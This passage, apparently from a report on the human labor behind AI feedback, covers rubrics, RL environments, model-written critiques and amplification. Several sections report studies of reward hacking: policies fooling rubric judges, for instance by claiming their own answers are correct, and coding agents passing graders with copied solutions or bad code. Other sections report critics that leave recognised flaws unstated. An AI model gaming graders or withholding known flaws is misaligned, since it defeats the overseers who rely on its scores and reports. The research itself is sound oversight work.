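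AI labels can also compete with carefully chosen human ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. They estimated that 3,800 human labels cost $316. GPT-5.2 labeled almost 26,000 comments for $28, plus $6 to filter out irrelevant comments beforehand. Three of the four classifiers did better with the larger set of AI labels, and the fourth with the human ones. Active selection gave no reliable advantage over random selection with either kind of label, perhaps because the filtering had already removed most uninformative comments.

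The AI labels were only this good because people had worked out how to ask the question. In a pilot, human labelers agreed poorly when asked only whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. The researchers split this into two questions, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The same change helped GPT-5.2. It labeled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile when asked one question, but 34% when asked two, which was close to the human rate.

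### Checking the judge

The main objection to AI feedback is that the policy can learn the judge's mistakes. Different people's careless errors partly cancel out over many labels, but an AI judge can make the same error every time, and then more labels don't help. In the TikTok study, every version of the AI labeler marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points.

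Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. If a moderation team sends only uncertain cases to people, more of the AI-trained classifiers' errors will go unreviewed.

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that checking a judge takes far fewer labels than replacing it. Suppose the judge agrees with people a fraction *p* of the time, and a developer wants to measure this to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence. The number of human labels needed is about

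n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

If *p* is 75% and *m* is three percentage points, about 800 labels are needed. At a minute each and $20 an hour, they cost about $267. The number needed doesn't depend on how many pairs the judge goes on to label.

But good average agreement can hide serious errors on particular topics. Hakimi and colleagues sorted their comments into 22 topics. Measuring agreement equally precisely on each topic would take about 17,600 labels, more than four times the number of human labels in their training set. Banerjee and colleagues used only 50 comparisons per task to validate the judge that measured their win rates, so its 76% agreement with one of the human checkers on helpfulness has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

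Agreement with people isn't a complete test either. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels generated with different instructions. One predicted human choices 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%. When each was used to train a policy with reinforcement learning, people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time. The researchers concluded that the real test is to train a policy and have people judge its answers.

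### The work left for people

People still write the principles and decide what to change when training produces the wrong behavior. They also supply at least some of the prompts, or example prompts that a model can use to write more. Some methods also need human labels, either to train the AI judge or to cover qualities, such as helpfulness, that the AI labels don't. When an answer is hard to evaluate, people may have to judge it themselves, perhaps with the help of a model's critique.

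They also have to test the results, which can take more judgments than the training data did:

| Experiment | AI labels for training | Human judgments for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness training at Anthropic | 182,831 | 18,409 |
| Fixed-budget comparison | about 215,000 | 200 |
| TikTok comments | 24,774 | 4,350 |

The Anthropic figure includes tests of helpfulness and of models trained on human labels for comparison. In the TikTok study, three or six people judged each of the 1,200 test comments, because a single opinion was too unreliable to serve as the correct answer. The test set took 4,350 human judgments, compared with 3,800 for the human training set, so training only on AI labels would have saved less than half of the total. The saving would grow if the researchers reused the test set for later classifiers, as long as the comments and the definition of hostility stayed much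 the same.

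## Paying experts to write tasks and grading criteria

People can also do their work before training starts, by writing a task and a grader that scores any attempt at it. The policy can then try the task hundreds of times without a person judging each attempt. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data company Mercor describes a shift around 2024 from low-skilled crowdwork to teams of software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who build tests and training tasks. Mercor sells this kind of work, but other evidence also shows a growing market for it.

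### Answers a program can check

The simplest grader is a program, and the score it computes is called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-documented public example. It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In coding, the grader ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

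R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

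Over about 1.6 passes through the training questions, R1-Zero attempted each one about 26 times and wrote 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on a US high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Renting the computers for this stage would have cost about $202,000. Paying people $20 an hour to judge every answer for one minute would have cost nearly $1.8 million.

DeepSeek saved still more by using questions that people had already written for exams and contests. Programming contest sites don't publish all their tests, so for thousands of those problems an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate more tests. The researchers checked these against solutions that past contestants had written, discarding tests that correct solutions failed and keeping tests that exposed flaws in incorrect ones.

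Automatic grading works only if a program can recognize a good answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. It used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked overoptimization. In one experiment, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests.

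A grading program can also check the wrong thing. According to Barber and Denain, a coding agent may find the solution online or in later versions of the software. It may also pass every test with badly designed code.

### Answers that need a rubric

Medical questions seldom have one correct answer that a program can check for. An expert can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a model can check whether an answer meets each one. HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical conversations, uses such rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026). The criteria average about ten per conversation and 185 for each of the 262 physicians Arora and colleagues worked with.

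Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics with 7 to 20 criteria for training. One way they calculated the reward was

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to recommend emergency care. An answer that omits this but meets the other three scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. An expert may therefore list the right criteria but choose weights that reward a dangerous answer. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing a model the rubric and having it assign an overall score.

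They also tested whether experts need to write the rubrics at all, by training models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing them on 1,000 others. Training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Training with model-written rubrics gave a similar score, 35.9%, when the model writing them saw a reference answer, but only 32.0% when it didn't. An expert who has written or approved a good answer may therefore not need to write the rubric too.

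Other researchers try to reuse expert work. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) collects expert grading once and turns it into a rubric that can score many later attempts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a model to write criteria that separate expert writing from the policy's own. This improved the policy's writing, though the criteria may be biased toward the model they were developed against.

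Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI argue for having human experts write the grading criteria. They report that the company's experts write 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. An expert grades an answer and checks that the AI judge gives the same verdict. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart", so the expert had to define alliteration more precisely. A second expert reviews each set of criteria.

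Training a four-billion-parameter model on about 900 of these tasks raised the share of criteria it met from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times as large met 73.9% without this training. The result comes from a single training run, and Surge AI, which sells expert data, has a commercial interest in it.

Once a rubric exists, having a model apply it costs little. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model graded about 12,800 answers against expert-written criteria for around $12. Human grading would have cost about $4,300, at one minute per answer and $20 an hour.

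### When the criteria are wrong or incomplete

A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak AI judge and a stronger one, and used three leading models to check the judges' decisions. Among criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

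Both judges wrongly gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for claims the answer only hinted at, and for being on roughly the right topic. A policy can also earn credit by announcing that its answer is correct. When *OPD Before RL* (2026) had a model regrade answers without rewarding such announcements, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

A better judge can't make up for a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a model-written rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital city, so an answer with another factual error still gets full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Even after training with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric rated the trained policy above the original, while models grading without it did the reverse. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less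 accurate and less concise, perhaps because most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something.

Rubrics, like reward models, may also need updating as the model being trained changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria during training, and between 30% and 61% of the criteria on two other datasets. An expert's criteria may therefore be only a first draft, although a model can do some of the revising.

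### Simulated workplaces

Many jobs involve a series of actions, such as searching a customer database and then issuing a refund. To practice these, a policy needs an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace or task with a built-in grader. Barber and Denain's examples include copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal. In the Excel copy, a task might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the table with a reference solution.

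Specialized startups build many of these environments. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge AI sell them too, and AI developers increasingly build their own. Software companies sometimes help with copies of their own products. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of the workplace chat program Slack at around $300,000. One environment can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Coding environments are cheaper to set up and often contain just one task.

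Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. At Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments, a typical task takes about a week. Coming up with the task and writing a first version of the grader is usually the easy part. Most of the time goes into making the grader fair and hard to cheat.

A researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the website copies used as training environments are too buggy to be useful. A task that the model being trained never completes may be impossible, so a second person may have to check by trying it without seeing the solution.

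### Expert time per attempt

The human cost of a task depends heavily on how often developers use it:

human cost per attempt = (hours per task × hourly pay) / (attempts per run × number of runs)

Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for its engineers, so a week of an engineer's work costs about $6,700 at the midpoint. The table shows this cost and the usual market prices, each spread over two amounts of training.

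| Human cost of the task | One run with 16 attempts | Five runs with 64 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $12.50 per attempt | $0.63 per attempt |
| $2,000 | $125 per attempt | $6.25 per attempt |
| $6,700 (one engineer for a week) | $419 per attempt | $21 per attempt |

In the earlier worked example, an expert took an hour to judge each long episode, at a cost of $100. A task that costs $2,000 to write works out to about a sixteenth of that per attempt if it is reused heavily. If it is used for only 16 attempts, it costs $125 per attempt, and having the expert judge each one would be cheaper.

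At 320 attempts, the engineer's week of work comes to seven and a half minutes per attempt. If four developers buy the same task and each use it for 320 attempts, that falls to under two minutes. But developers often want tasks to themselves, and two founders said exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.

Tasks also become less useful as models improve, so developers have to buy harder ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees want the model being trained to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. By the uncertainty formula used earlier for labels, a pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.14 bits if it succeeds 2% of the time.

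Unlike a reward model, which can score answers to new prompts, a grader scores only the task it was written for, so the human work grows with the number of tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suspects that skills learned from such tasks stay close to the areas trained on, which would mean paying for tasks in every field. Mehta and colleagues report some evidence against this. A model trained on simulated customer support improved from 18.8% to 25.6% on a test with very different tasks, such as synchronizing databases.

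### How much a task should cost

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues argued that developers were spending too little on each task. An attempt at one of the most advanced tasks then took about 100,000 tokens, or $1.50 at the price they used. With five runs of 64 attempts, a task would use $480 of computing, which they expected to rise to $2,400 within a year. Because each task would use so much computing, they considered it inefficient to spend much less than $500 on writing one, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars.

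Erdil and colleagues sell such tasks through their company, Mechanize. They cite DeepSeek-R1 for the 64 attempts per run, but DeepSeek reports using 16, which would reduce the lifetime computing cost from $2,400 to $600. The figure of 64 may still be realistic for newer training, since some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128 attempts.

Ryan Greenblatt gave a lower estimate in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog. Greenblatt put the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Greenblatt thought Erdil and colleagues might be overstating average spending per task tenfold or more, partly because many training tasks are small, and found it more plausible that developers would pay thousands of dollars for some high-quality tasks than for the typical one.

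The comparison with tires shows that spending almost nothing on tasks is wasteful, but it doesn't show how much to spend. Suppose the benefit of training is proportional to

Cᵃ × Tᵇ

where *C* is spending on computing, *T* is spending on tasks, and *a* and *b* measure how much each one helps. With a fixed budget, the best choice is to spend *b*/*a* times as much on tasks as on computing. Equal spending is best only if the two exponents are equal. If *b* is a tenth of *a*, the developer should spend a tenth as much on tasks, close to what Greenblatt expects. Nobody has published good estimates of these exponents for leading models.

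Barber and Denain report prices mostly below the few thousand dollars that Erdil and colleagues predicted. These prices cover only tasks that developers buy. An average over all training tasks would also include old exam questions and tasks that models write, which cost far less, so it could be closer to Greenblatt's view.

### Is this alignment work?

Most of these tasks teach a skill, such as fixing software or filling in a spreadsheet. Some teach a model to be honest, to refuse harmful requests, or to stay within its instructions. About 7% of the questions that DeepSeek lists for reinforcement learning (12,000 of roughly 166,000) concern harmlessness.

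One reason to count all the tasks as alignment work is that every grader is a way of teaching the model what people want. A single rubric can reward an agent for fixing a bug and penalize it for deleting a customer's files. A carelessly written grader can do harm even when the task only teaches a skill, because a model that earns rewards by fooling its tests learns to cheat. An engineer who spends days closing loopholes is working on the problem that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot that hides messes instead of cleaning them up.

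A developer with no interest in alignment would still buy most expert-written tasks and grading criteria, which is the argument against counting them as a cost of alignment. The alignment tax covers only the extra cost of making a system aligned, and an unaligned coding agent needs coding tasks too. Mechanize says its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy. It advertises a separate job, at $500,000 a year, for someone to build tests for misaligned behavior. Barber and Denain note that people in the industry usually treat RLHF and Constitutional AI as separate from RL environments, often with different companies involved.

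The narrower count makes more sense for measuring the alignment tax. It should include tasks that teach honesty, refusal or restraint, and any checking beyond what a developer would pay for just to get a capable model. That extra checking is hard to separate out, because a grader that is easy to cheat also wastes computing, so a developer who only wanted capability would still pay to prevent some cheating. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, and 7% of them are about harmlessness. The alignment cost is $700,000 if only those tasks count, over $5 million if half the cost of the other tasks also counts because it went into preventing cheating, and $10 million if everything counts.

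## Model-written critiques as help for human evaluators

Experts can't write a test or a rubric for every task in advance, so people still have to judge some answers directly. A model can help by writing a critique, or list of flaws, for the person to read before judging the answer. The hope is that checking a flaw takes much less time than finding it.

The earlier worked example assumed that a critique would cut an expert's review from an hour to ten minutes, and the bill for 50,000 judgments from $5 million to about $830,000. This saving requires the critic to list one real flaw and the expert to trust that the critic missed nothing. If the critic instead lists four possible flaws and each takes ten minutes to check, the review takes 40 minutes and the bill is $3.3 million. If the expert then spends another half hour looking for flaws the critic missed, the review takes 70 minutes and the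 bill rises to $5.8 million. The saving therefore depends on how many of the listed flaws are real, how many the critic misses, and how much experts trust it.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an early critic at OpenAI. It critiqued summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers first wrote critiques of a model's summaries, pointing out, for example, that a story about a medieval kingdom was actually set in a video game. The researchers trained a model to imitate these critiques, then had labelers mark which of the model's critiques were helpful and trained it on those judgments too.

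To measure how much the critic helped, the researchers asked labelers to write down every flaw they could find in a summary. Labelers who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more serious ones.

Because a longer list of flaws could contain more false ones, the researchers included summaries in which a labeler had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unassisted labelers' criticisms valid, and 71% of the assisted labelers'. Because assisted labelers wrote more criticisms, they made more valid ones per summary (0.96 compared with 0.62) but also more invalid ones (about 0.39 compared with 0.23).

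An earlier trial shows what this did to the cost:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary | Labor per flaw at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | $2.82 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | $1.83 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | $1.59 |

Labelers found more flaws with model-written critiques than without them, in about the same time. Each additional flaw was associated with about a minute more of work. The critiques probably saved labelers some searching time, which they used to write up more flaws.

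Training the critic also took labor. The summary data included about 15,000 human-written critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness. If a critique took five minutes to write and a judgment took one minute, that is nearly 2,000 hours of work, or $39,000. At a saving of $1.23 per flaw, the critic would have to help people find about 32,000 flaws to pay for itself. Later critics may take much less labor to train. Saunders and colleagues found that InstructGPT models wrote surprisingly helpful critiques with no training on the task, and *Bootstrapping models to critique chain-of-thought* reports that models can learn to write good critiques from very few human examples by training on their own outputs.

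The results were weaker when labelers chose between two answers, as they usually do in RLHF. Critiques made labelers faster at choosing, but any gain in accuracy from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Human-written critiques made the choices more accurate, which suggests that the model wasn't yet a good enough critic.

### Flaws a model recognizes but doesn't mention

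A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models recognized more flaws than they stated. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One was to keep the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. The other was to have the model criticize both answers and keep the one whose stated flaw people considered less serious.

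Choosing summaries by the model's ratings gave better results than choosing them by its critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that increasing a model's size improved its critiques more than its summaries. But the gap between recognizing flaws and stating them was about the same at every size. An evaluator who relies on the critiques would miss the flaws they leave out.

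Part of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge about flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to recognize a careless labeler's writing style and rate an answer poorly without finding anything wrong with it. The gap also depended on the task. On addition problems and a reading test, selecting answers by critique gave better results than selecting them by the model's ratings, probably because the critique method included a perfect check of whether each stated flaw was real.

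### Planting bugs to train a critic

Code is harder to evaluate than a summary. If a critique makes an obscure claim about a program, a labeler may not know whether it is true, or whether the critic has missed something worse. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by having contractors insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. The contractors also ran an existing critic three times and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one run.

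The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers used these comparisons to train the critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because labelers agreed less about which critiques were good.

By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did after this training.

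CriticGPT also did better than the people it was meant to help. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed code for comparison, and people preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, which would cost $83 at $100 an hour.

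The comparison is less clear for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The paper's abstract says that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives 63% as the rate at which people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. These bugs were also easier for people to find, since a labeler had already caught each one.

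Both models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so the researchers had to choose a length. The main version of CriticGPT made four comments per program on average.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so their main contribution was to filter out the critic's mistakes. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. These reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone.

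CriticGPT also found problems in existing training data. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that one labeler had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a second labeler who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second labelers did so for 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the first includes only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

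None of this proves that critiques lead to more accurate labels. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, described a more direct test in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). People judged whether programs were correct without running them, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the results of automatic tests. People did better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether assisted labels train a better policy, because the experiment would have been too expensive. Their programs were mostly short, so the results may not carry over to an agent's changes across many files.

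### Non-experts working with a model

To test whether help works on judgments that people can't make alone, researchers need tasks where someone else knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model must be more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts evaluate the results only at the end.

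The researchers simplified this by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model instead of reading critiques. One set of questions came from specialized exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes to read a story and answer questions about it.

| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Stories |
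|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

The story results are good evidence that help from a model can make paid time more productive. Reading a whole story would take 15 to 30 minutes. With a five-minute limit, people answered 77% of questions correctly with the model and 49% without it. They asked the model for relevant quotations and checked them against the text. The exam questions had no such limit, and the conversations averaged about 11 turns per question, so the help probably made those questions take longer.

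On each of the two tasks, Bowman and colleagues left out the best of the five participants because that person did better alone than the model did. The results therefore apply only to people who know less than their assistant. The remaining four participants were also sometimes overconfident. On exam questions where their combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

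Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model lasted more than one turn. They suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is more accurate than the person or the model alone only while people can answer some questions that the model gets wrong, and such questions become rarer as models improve.

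In one experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects they were unlikely to know much about. They were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to a model, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question, so at $20 an hour, a developer would have paid about $2.33 per label for labels that were less accurate than the model's own answers.

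### When the critique is wrong

These participants did worse than the model partly because they often accepted its answer when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a person involved.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how to prevent this at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on sentences written by the company's Gemini model. The tests focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 67% for one person working alone.

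Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were much more accurate than unaided raters when the AI was right, and clearly less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy didn't measurably improve. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the AI's hidden verdict was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. This suggests that a critique should quote the faulty passage and the evidence against it, and leave the verdict to the rater. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from relying too much on wrong verdicts.

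*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found over-reliance. Showing people an AI's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion.

Developers can train critics on errors that people know how to check, as McAleese and colleagues did with inserted bugs. This training made CriticGPT invent fewer problems than ChatGPT did, so people saw fewer false criticisms that could mislead them. However, the inserted errors have to resemble real ones, which Leike considers difficult. A better critic also doesn't make people better at noticing its remaining mistakes. If they accept whatever it reports, their labels will be about as good as the critic's own, and the developer could save money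 by using the critic alone.

Practice may help people more than an assistant does. In a later round of the Google DeepMind trials, a more experienced pool of raters working unaided was 83% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75% in the first round. Showing them evidence no longer produced a measurable gain, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

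### Where human time was saved

The clearest labor saving in the Google DeepMind trials came from asking people about fewer sentences. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, and people judged only the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences, or 15%. Several people rated each of these, and the majority decided. The combined labels were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people voting on every sentence. Evidence from the assistant raised the combined figure to 91.3%, though some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so it may work less well on new ones.

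Another way to save time is to train the model to write answers that are easier to check. In an experiment that Leike described, one model learned to solve school mathematics problems in a way that convinced a small checking model. A second model learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and the checker learned to tell them apart. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became faster and more accurate as training continued, whereas training the solver only to be correct made them less accurate. But the solver trained to write checkable solutions performed well below what it could have achieved, and lower performance makes a method less competitive, just as needing more human time does.

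## Splitting hard judgments into easier ones

Critiques help people who can judge an answer as a whole. Some answers are too long or complicated to judge this way, such as a summary of a novel the person hasn't read. Researchers have proposed splitting these judgments into parts that a model can already handle, so that a person only has to consider the results.

### Amplification and distillation, step by step

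*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People's judgments could be far from the best, and learning from real outcomes would mean waiting ten years for each one.

With amplification, a person comparing designs first splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the current model answer these questions separately. The person then combines the answers into an overall judgment, which involves value judgments such as how much risk to accept.

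The next step is distillation. Developers train the model to give the overall answer directly, without the splitting. The model is now a little better than before, and its copies can help the person with harder questions. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person answering questions with help from a model M, so each round of training amounts to

new M = a model trained to imitate Amp(old M)

At first M answers at random, but the person can answer some very simple questions alone, and M learns to copy those answers. With M's help, the person can then answer questions that split into simple ones, and M learns to answer those too. If this keeps working, M eventually gives roughly the answers that a huge team of people would have reached together, though it may reach them quite differently.

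### The labor on a large tree

Suppose each question splits into four parts, and the splitting continues for six levels. The full tree then contains

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461 questions

The 4,096 questions at the bottom, called leaves, are simple enough to answer directly. If people spent ten minutes on every question in the tree, answering the top question would take about 910 hours and cost $18,200 at $20 an hour.

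If a model can already answer the four parts of the top question, a person only has to split the question and combine the answers. If that takes ten minutes, a training example costs $3.33, and 10,000 of them cost about $33,000, less than two full trees.

The model must first learn to answer those four parts, and before that, the parts of each part. If each of the seven levels of questions needs 10,000 examples, the total cost is about $233,000. Another level of splitting would quadruple the number of questions at the bottom of the tree but add only $33,000. Human work grows in proportion to the depth of the tree, while the number of questions grows exponentially with depth.

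Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reduce the human work further by training a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. This second model produces the training examples for M, so the person only has to provide enough demonstrations to keep the second model accurate. As with reward models, the person has to continue this work throughout training, because M's answers to the parts keep changing.

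The researchers tested this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. Training required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to a program that played the part of the person, depending on the task. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. If a person spent one minute on each, 24,000 calls would cost $8,000, while ten million correct answers would cost $3.3 million. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training but used about twice as much computing per question.

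These savings depend on the program splitting problems perfectly. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and they acknowledged that the experiments didn't show whether people could split interesting real-world problems.

### Splitting the evaluation instead

Recursive reward modeling applies the same idea to judging a model's work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a process in which developers first train a model on tasks that people can judge unaided. That model helps people judge a second model's work on harder tasks, the second helps them judge a third's, and so on. At each stage, developers train a reward model on people's judgments, as in ordinary RLHF.

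A person training a model to write fantasy novels would have to read each novel in full to rate it properly. With recursive reward modeling, AI assistants would help by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people could train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

The method relies on the claim that evaluating is easier than doing. Similarly, in computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. The claim fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, because deciding whether "yes" is right is as hard as answering the question. It becomes plausible again if the model also has to explain its answer, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

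The split also has to cover everything people care about. If none of the assistants checks whether a novel copies an existing book, training does nothing to discourage copying.

### Ought's experiments with people

Between 2018 and 2020, the nonprofit research lab Ought tested whether people could solve problems in pieces, with each person seeing only a small part. Ought called this factored cognition. The tests used only people because the models of the time weren't good enough at open-ended reasoning.

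Splitting the work made it much slower. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions, most of them on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of a question. Questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split. Ought believed the participants could learn to answer them reliably with more practice and time.

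*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a related experiment in which 103 programmers took turns working on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes before passing notes and code to the next. They spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours could have been enough for at least 32. The comparison isn't rigorous, since most of the programmers had little practice and they spread their time over too many problems. But it shows how much handovers can hinder work. Some programmers needed the full ten minutes just to read the notes. In one chain of 41 people, nobody fixed a one-line bug that probably kept them from solving the problem.

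In 2019 Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers, partly because any interesting task produced an enormous tree of subtasks. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new setup. Two experts each reported a critic's opinion of a music album, one honestly and the other trying to fool a judge. The judge had to decide which expert was honest, but could read only 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, which both experts answered. For each question, a different judge used the same procedure to decide which answer was honest.

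These trees also grew too large. One was still unfinished after more than two months, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree to explore, which is close to how debate works.

The most detailed results come from Ought (2020). An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review rated each step of the argument without seeing the other steps. Ought rejected the whole claim if any step looked weak.

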